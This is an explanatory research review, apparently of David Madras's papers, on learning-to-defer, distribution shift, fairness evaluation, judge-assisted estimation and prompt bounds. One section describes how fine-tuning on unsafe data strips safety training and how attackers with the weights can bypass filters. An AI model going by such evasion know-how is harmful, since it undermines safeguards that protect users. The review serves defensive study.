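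The cause is the denominator in the shares above. With several experts, it becomes 1 plus the sum of their chances of being right. On case A, the two ordinary labels have shares of 0.44 and 0.19 when there is one doctor. With eight equally good doctors, the shares shrink to 0.12 and 0.05, and a network learning from limited data has more trouble telling the two labels apart. Liu and colleagues address this by giving credit on each training case only to the expert the network already rates highest among those who were right. With this change, the error rate on the dog photographs fell slightly as they added specialists.

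They also used two image datasets, MiceBone and Chaoyang, with labels from human annotators. On MiceBone, going from two annotators to eight raised the standard method's error rate from 15.2% to 16.7%, while the new method's fell from 15.2% to 13.4%. On Chaoyang, both error rates rose, but the new method's rose less. Recorded human judgments are more realistic than simulated ones, but these annotators never worked with the system.

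Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, objected that this remedy teaches the network to lower its rating of every other expert who was right. An expert who starts with a slightly lower rating can fall further behind even when right, and the network may stop considering a rare specialist. They instead gave each expert a separate output that estimates only that expert's chance of being right, then compared these estimates with the label probabilities. In their tests, theirs was the only method that stayed stable as the number of experts grew.

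Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) reversed the arrangement in *Learning to Help in Multi-Class Settings*. They considered a small on-device model that cannot be retrained, and trained a larger model on a server to help with the cases the small model passes on. They credit Madras and his co-authors as the first to consider an expert who handles the rejected cases.

### Experts who change

People also get tired. In one study of 197 radiologists, the share of healthy mammograms they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick cite this result in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) as a reason to let the deferral rule vary over time. Their system uses a running record of whether the expert's recent answers were right. They tested it by replaying, in the original order, the answers of three people who had labelled CIFAR-10 images.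 Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a rule that ignored time, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the benefit came from learning the expert's usual pattern in advance. In simulations based on the same three people, withholding all feedback about recent answers reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the pattern. The researchers also reported gains on chest X-rays, but they simulated the radiologist and exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

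*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) makes the expert's tiredness depend on the system's own choices. The simulated expert improves at first and then declines as cases accumulate, so handing over an easy case in the morning may make a mistake more likely in the afternoon. The system therefore learns to plan ahead, within a limit on how many cases it may hand over. This is more realistic than the 2018 formula, which treats each case separately, but the fatigue curves are still assumptions.

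A system in use also gets less information than one in training. If it decides a case itself, it doesn't receive the expert's answer. Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, designed a method for this situation that also allows the available experts to change. It occasionally picks an action at random to keep learning. Without some exploration, a system that had stopped deferring to a tired doctor might not detect that the doctor's judgment had recovered after rest. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, the method's average shortfall against the best fixed rule of the same type shrinks towards zero.

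### A test with real people

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) asked whether deferral changes how well people decide. They first showed that common deferral methods pass on a disproportionate number of cases from whichever class was rare in training. In a chest X-ray dataset where the rare class made up 3.2% of the training images, methods that deferred about a tenth of all cases deferred between 38% and 48% of the rare ones. The person who receives the deferred cases may therefore see a larger share of rare cases than usual.

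They then recruited participants online and analysed results from 226 of them. Each participant classified 150 galaxy images that a deferral method had passed to humans, labelling each galaxy as smooth or not smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each type, while in each of the other two groups, 90% of the images were of one type. People did worse on whichever type was more common in their set. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 72% in the balanced group but 62% in the group that saw mostly smooth ones.

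Accuracy fell on the common type, unlike in the familiar problem of airport screeners who miss a rare weapon. Pesenti and colleagues think people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. They describe this explanation as exploratory. In the lopsided groups, people who switched answers after a long run were more likely to be wrong.

The participants were not astronomers, they received no feedback, and the researchers set the proportions. The study also didn't compare a deferring system with a person or model working alone, so it doesn't show whether deferral helps overall. Pesenti and colleagues summarise earlier user studies, which had mixed results. Patrick Hemmer and colleagues found in 2023 that people felt more capable and more satisfied when they worked on deferred cases than on random ones. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues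 found in 2022 that showing people the model's prediction shifted their answers towards it.

The galaxy result weakens the 2018 method's assumption of a fixed decision-maker. A doctor's past error rate of 5% on cases like B was measured when those cases arrived mixed with others. If the model starts sending the doctor almost nothing else, the rate may change, and the gate will have learned from records that no longer apply. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix of cases they receive may be unbalanced, or accounting for the effect in the deferral method.

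## How did the work extend to unfamiliar data and language models?

A model can hand off difficult cases only if something identifies them, which is hardest when a case is unlike the model's training data. Researchers call this difference between training data and the data in use distribution shift. Madras wrote two papers about this kind of problem as a doctoral student, and after joining Google he worked on the safety and evaluation of language models.

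### Predictions that the data don't settle

*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) proposed a way to check whether the training data determine a model's prediction on a new input. A developer could check this by training twenty neural networks on the same data, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. If the networks fit the data about equally well but disagree about the new input, the data don't determine the answer, and any one network's prediction depends partly on those random numbers. Training twenty networks takes a lot of computation, whereas the proposed method takes less and needs only one trained model.

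A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. Changing them in some directions quickly worsens the fit to the training data, while changing them in other directions, called flat directions, hardly affects it. If a small change in a flat direction alters the prediction for a new input, the training data don't determine that prediction.

The method first uses the second derivatives of the training loss to find the *m* steepest directions. For each new input, it calculates the gradient of the prediction, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to each parameter. It then removes the part of the gradient along the steep directions and uses the length of the remainder as the score. Madras and his co-authors proved that this score is approximately proportional to how much predictions vary among nearby models that fit the data equally well.

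In a hypothetical example, a model predicts house prices as *a* × (size) + *b* × (rooms). Both features are on a common scale, and they are equal for every house in the training data. Only the sum *a* + *b* affects the fit, so raising *a* and lowering *b* by the same amount is a flat direction. The score for a new house is the difference between its two features divided by √2. A house with values of 3 and 1 scores 1.41. A house with values of 3 and 3 scores zero, even if it is larger than any house in the training data, because every model that fits the data predicts the same price for it.

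On four datasets, the correlation between the scores and the actual disagreement among twenty trained networks ranged from 0.50 to 0.87. Results on photographs of celebrities were less consistent. For these tests, the researchers picked training images in which a label always matched an irrelevant attribute, so that, for example, all the men wore glasses and nobody else did. The resulting classifiers were wrong on at least 90% of the photos that broke the pattern, and the score was supposed to flag those photos.

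One version of the score ranked a pattern-breaking photo above an ordinary one 77% of the time on the task with men and glasses, compared with 50% for guessing. It did slightly worse than guessing on two tasks that involved predicting whether a person was labelled attractive. Another version did better on those two tasks but reached only 36% on the task with men and glasses. To rely on the score, a user would have needed to know in advance which version suited the task. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) also used the score.

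### Objects in unusual settings

Image models often rely on an object's surroundings to recognise it. If most cows in the training photos stand on grass, a model may miss a cow on a road or report one in an empty field. In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel (2021) looked for photos where an object appears in an unusual setting or is missing from a typical one. They searched COCO, a large public collection in which people have labelled the objects and written captions.

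They defined "unusual" in two ways. The first uses nearby objects. If cows usually appear with a large area of grass, a photo of cows without grass is unusual. The second compares a photo's captions with the average caption for photos that contain the object. The two definitions can give different results. A photo of cows standing on pavement is unusual by the first but not by the second, because the cows are still the photo's main subject. A photo of a giraffe with some cows on the grass behind it is unusual only by the second.

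Madras and Zemel chose twelve objects and compared several training methods on the difficult photos. They also used Waterbirds, an older test whose makers pasted pictures of birds onto land or water backgrounds. One method, group DRO, sorts the training images by object and setting and concentrates on whichever group the model handles worst. A simpler method gives the rarer groups more weight. The figures below are the probability that a model ranks a difficult photo with the object above a difficult photo without it (for Waterbirds, one type of bird above the other).

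| Test | Ordinary training | More weight for rare groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.691 | 0.744 | 0.929 |
| COCO, unusual nearby objects | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.911 |
| COCO, unusual overall scene | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.849 |

Group DRO improved on ordinary training by 0.238 on the artificial Waterbirds images but by only 0.046 and 0.023 on the real photographs, where the simpler method did about as well. A researcher who used only Waterbirds would have greatly overestimated how much group DRO helps on real photographs. Madras and Zemel suggest that such methods look better on Waterbirds because the groups available in training describe exactly what changes in the test. In real photographs, the groups capture only part of what makes a scene unusual. Models that did better on difficult photos also tended to do worse on easy ones.

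### Unsafe examples in a customer's data

Companies usually give language models safety training before releasing them. A customer may then fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. A shop might fine-tune a model on its old customer service chats, some of which contain insults, and end up with a chatbot that insults people. Zhao and colleagues studied this problem in a paper presented at the ICML conference in 2024. Madras was the third of its five authors.

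They built datasets that, by default, were half unsafe examples and half a mix of safe examples and ordinary tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. The unsafe examples contained social bias, toxic language or harmful advice. Fine-tuning on these datasets quickly undid the earlier safety training. Larger models learned bias faster than smaller ones, but models of all sizes learned toxicity at a similar rate.

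The obvious remedy is another round of safety training. This worked, but the models also forgot some of what the customer wanted them to learn. To measure the loss, the researchers gave a model the beginning of an example it had learned and compared its continuation with the original. The forgetting rate is

(word overlap before safety training) − (word overlap after safety training).

If the overlap for an insulting reply falls from 0.9 to 0.3, its forgetting rate is 0.6. If the overlap for a reply about delivery times falls from 0.9 to 0.85, the rate is 0.05.

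Unsafe examples had much higher forgetting rates than the others. The gap grew with model size, and the smallest model, with 334 million parameters, had no gap. Zhao and colleagues think larger models are better at representing meaning, so training on safe text mostly displaces text that contradicts it. They didn't test this explanation directly, but they found the same pattern when they retrained only a model's top layer, which counts against the idea that the gap grows simply because larger models have more parameters to adjust.

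Their method, ForgetFilter, uses the gap to clean the customer's data:

1. Save a copy of the safety-trained model.
2. Fine-tune the model on all the customer's data.
3. Fine-tune the result on a set of safe examples.
4. Calculate the forgetting rate of every customer example, and delete those above a threshold (0.1 by default).
5. Return to the saved copy and fine-tune it on the remaining data.

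The model from steps 2 and 3 only sorts the data, so the final model never trains on the deleted examples. The method requires an extra round of training on the customer's data and another on the safe examples.

The main comparison used LLaMA-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. The bias score comes from questions that don't contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people will lose a place on a team. The score is 0 if the model shows no preference for stereotyped answers and 1 if it always gives them. The task score, out of 100, measures how well the model answers questions about a passage.

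| Treatment | Bias | Task score | Toxicity | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the customer's data | 0.00 | 45.7 | 0.03 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on the mixed data | 0.57 | 82.4 | 0.45 | 76.6 |
| Mixed data, then safety training | 0.01 | 75.7 | 0.05 | 68.1 |
| Mixed data, with self-correction | 0.10 | 82.6 | 0.29 | 76.4 |
| ForgetFilter | 0.08 | 83.1 | 0.11 | 77.8 |

Later safety training gave the safest model but lowered task performance by 6.7 points in the bias test and 8.5 in the toxicity test. ForgetFilter avoided that loss and removed most of the bias and toxicity. It did clearly better than self-correction on toxicity but only barely better on bias. Self-correction adds to the user's request an instruction to avoid stereotypes or toxic language, and the researchers had to train the model to follow such instructions.

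Repeated fine-tuning strengthened the case for filtering. When the researchers alternated between fine-tuning on mixed data and safety training, the bias came back almost immediately each time and grew worse over the rounds, apparently because safety training had suppressed what the model learned without removing it. With ForgetFilter, bias stayed much lower in every round.

The filter works only if the safe examples match the kind of harm in the data. After training on non-toxic text, the model's forgetting rate for toxic examples was about 60%. After training on unbiased text, it was about 19%, no higher than for unrelated examples, so the filter could not have told them apart. A provider therefore has to anticipate what might be wrong with a customer's data. The test datasets also contained an unusually large share of unsafe examples. The lowest share in the tests of the filter's accuracy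 was a quarter, and the filter was less accurate there than at higher shares. A shop's chat history might contain one insult in a thousand messages, and the experiments don't show how many good examples the filter would delete to find it.

### Defences in 2025 and 2026

ForgetFilter assumes that the company controls the fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can skip the filter. Much of the later research tries to change the model itself.

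These methods act at different stages. Vaccine, a 2024 method by Tiansheng Huang and colleagues, changes the original safety training so that later fine-tuning does less damage. Their Antidote, published in 2025, repairs a model after the customer has fine-tuned it. *Antibody* (2026) is designed to weaken the influence of harmful gradients, the changes that unsafe examples would make to a model's parameters. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses simulated attacks during training to prepare the model for real ones.

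None of this has solved the problem. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences weaken as training continues. Zhao and colleagues had already seen this happen to ordinary safety training in their repeated rounds. Attackers can also design data to get past a provider's filters. Zhao and colleagues didn't test ForgetFilter against someone who knew how it worked, so it is now best seen as an early method for cleaning data that is bad by accident.

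### Why unequal scores may not mean an unfair model

A provider also has to measure whether a model treats groups fairly, usually by comparing its accuracy across them. Pfohl and colleagues consider equal performance an unreliable sign of fairness, for reasons that an invented example can illustrate.

Suppose a hospital has two groups of patients, A and B. In both groups, every patient is either a clear case, with a 10% risk of a disease, or a borderline case, with a 40% risk. Predicting "no disease" for everyone is most accurate, and it is right for 90% of clear cases and 60% of borderline ones. If 80% of group A are clear cases but only 40% of group B are, accuracy is 84% for group A and 72% for group B. The model treats identical patients the same way, and the gap comes entirely from the different mix of cases in each group.

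Pfohl and colleagues suggest a second comparison that accounts for this. The evaluator reweights the whole population so that its mix of patients matches group B's, then compares the reweighted score with group B's actual score. Here both scores are 72%, so the mix explains the gap. If a difference remained, patients with the same recorded features would have different outcomes depending on their group, perhaps because the records omit something important.

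They tried this on US census data. In predicting income, differences in recorded features explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups. In predicting enrolment in public health insurance, those differences generally didn't explain much of the variation, and adding each person's group to the model's inputs improved predictions for nearly every group.

The adjustment can also hide a real fault. If a model did badly on borderline cases because its developers collected too few of them, it would make the same mistakes on borderline patients in both groups. The adjusted comparison would then show no problem, although group B would suffer more. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the adjusted comparison alongside the ordinary one. They also assume that accurate prediction serves the fairness goal, which may not be true if past injustice shaped the outcomes.

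Their analysis also complicates the aim of LAFTR's equalized-odds version, because forcing the groups' error rates to be equal may make predictions worse for someone.

### Evaluation with only a few human labels

Many evaluations need people to judge a model's output, which is slow. An automatic judge, often another language model, can label thousands of answers cheaply but may be systematically wrong. In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) studied how to combine automatic labels with only a few human ones.

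They started from an existing method called prediction-powered inference. To estimate how often a model refuses requests, it calculates

λ × (judge's rate on the large set) + (human rate on the small set) − λ × (judge's rate on the small set).

Suppose the judge labels 30% of 1,000 answers as refusals. On 20 other answers, people label 20% as refusals and the judge labels 25%. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.25, or 25%. With λ = 0, it is the human figure of 20%. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones, and is approximately the covariance of the two sets of labels divided by the variance of the judge's labels.

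With 20 labels, an estimate of that ratio can be far off, especially if the judge gives nearly the same answer every time, so that the denominator is close to zero. Eyre and Madras found that the standard version of the method, PPI++, can then do worse than ignoring the judge. Their simplest fix adds a positive number to the denominator, which pulls λ towards zero. Another replaces the straight-line adjustment of the judge's answers with an S-shaped curve.

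They tested the methods on more than 50,000 answers from several language models, with human labels for refusals. For one model, PPI++ had about 20% more error than the human labels alone, while both new methods had about 10% less. The advantage was greatest with around 20 labels and faded as the number of labels grew. With many labels, the S-shaped version could do worse than the human labels alone unless the researchers added a correction.

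This would help a small team that can check only a few dozen answers. But Eyre and Madras assumed that the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source, and left open what happens if the judge is less accurate for some groups of people than for others. QuEst, a 2025 paper by Eyre, Madras, Zemel and others, uses model predictions to estimate quantile-based measures, such as how bad the worst 5% of outputs are.

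### Can a short prompt come with a guarantee?

The most recent paper in Madras's dblp entry, last updated in November 2025, is about prompts, the written instructions people give to language models. Developers often try many prompts on a few examples and keep the best one. With so many possible prompts, one could easily succeed on those examples by luck, yet the chosen prompts usually work well on new cases. Madras and colleagues tried to explain this with a mathematical limit on the error.

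The limit they used in their experiments is

*e* + √(2*eK*/*n*) + 2*K*/*n*,

where *e* is the error rate on the *n* examples. *K* is larger for prompts that a language model finds improbable, and also includes a small term for the desired level of confidence. With 200 examples and an error rate of 10%, a prompt with *K* = 20 has a limit of about 44%, and one with *K* = 50 has a limit of about 82%. A natural-sounding prompt gets a better guarantee because there are fewer prompts that probable, so one is less likely to fit the examples by chance.

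The researchers' main idea was to describe the task to the language model before measuring a prompt's probability. For example, "Is this hate speech?" is unlikely in general but likely after a statement that the task is to detect hate speech. They tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public dataset of online comments, using an automatic search for prompts with low limits.

That prompt had the best limit, 0.468, and an error rate of 0.112 on test data. Without the description of the task, the best limit was 0.882. A search based only on accuracy selected a much longer prompt that made fewer errors on the training examples, but its limit was 1.63, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

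The researchers acknowledge that a guarantee of at most 46.8% errors is of little use for moderating comments. They consider it progress because they used only 150 to 300 examples, while earlier limits of this type needed far more data. Searching for a low limit may also produce better prompts. The two searches that included a description of the task or a longer prompt learned from data had the lowest test error rates, 0.112 and 0.104, compared with 0.141 for the search for accuracy alone. But the confidence intervals overlap and all the results come from one dataset, so the improvement could be due to chance.
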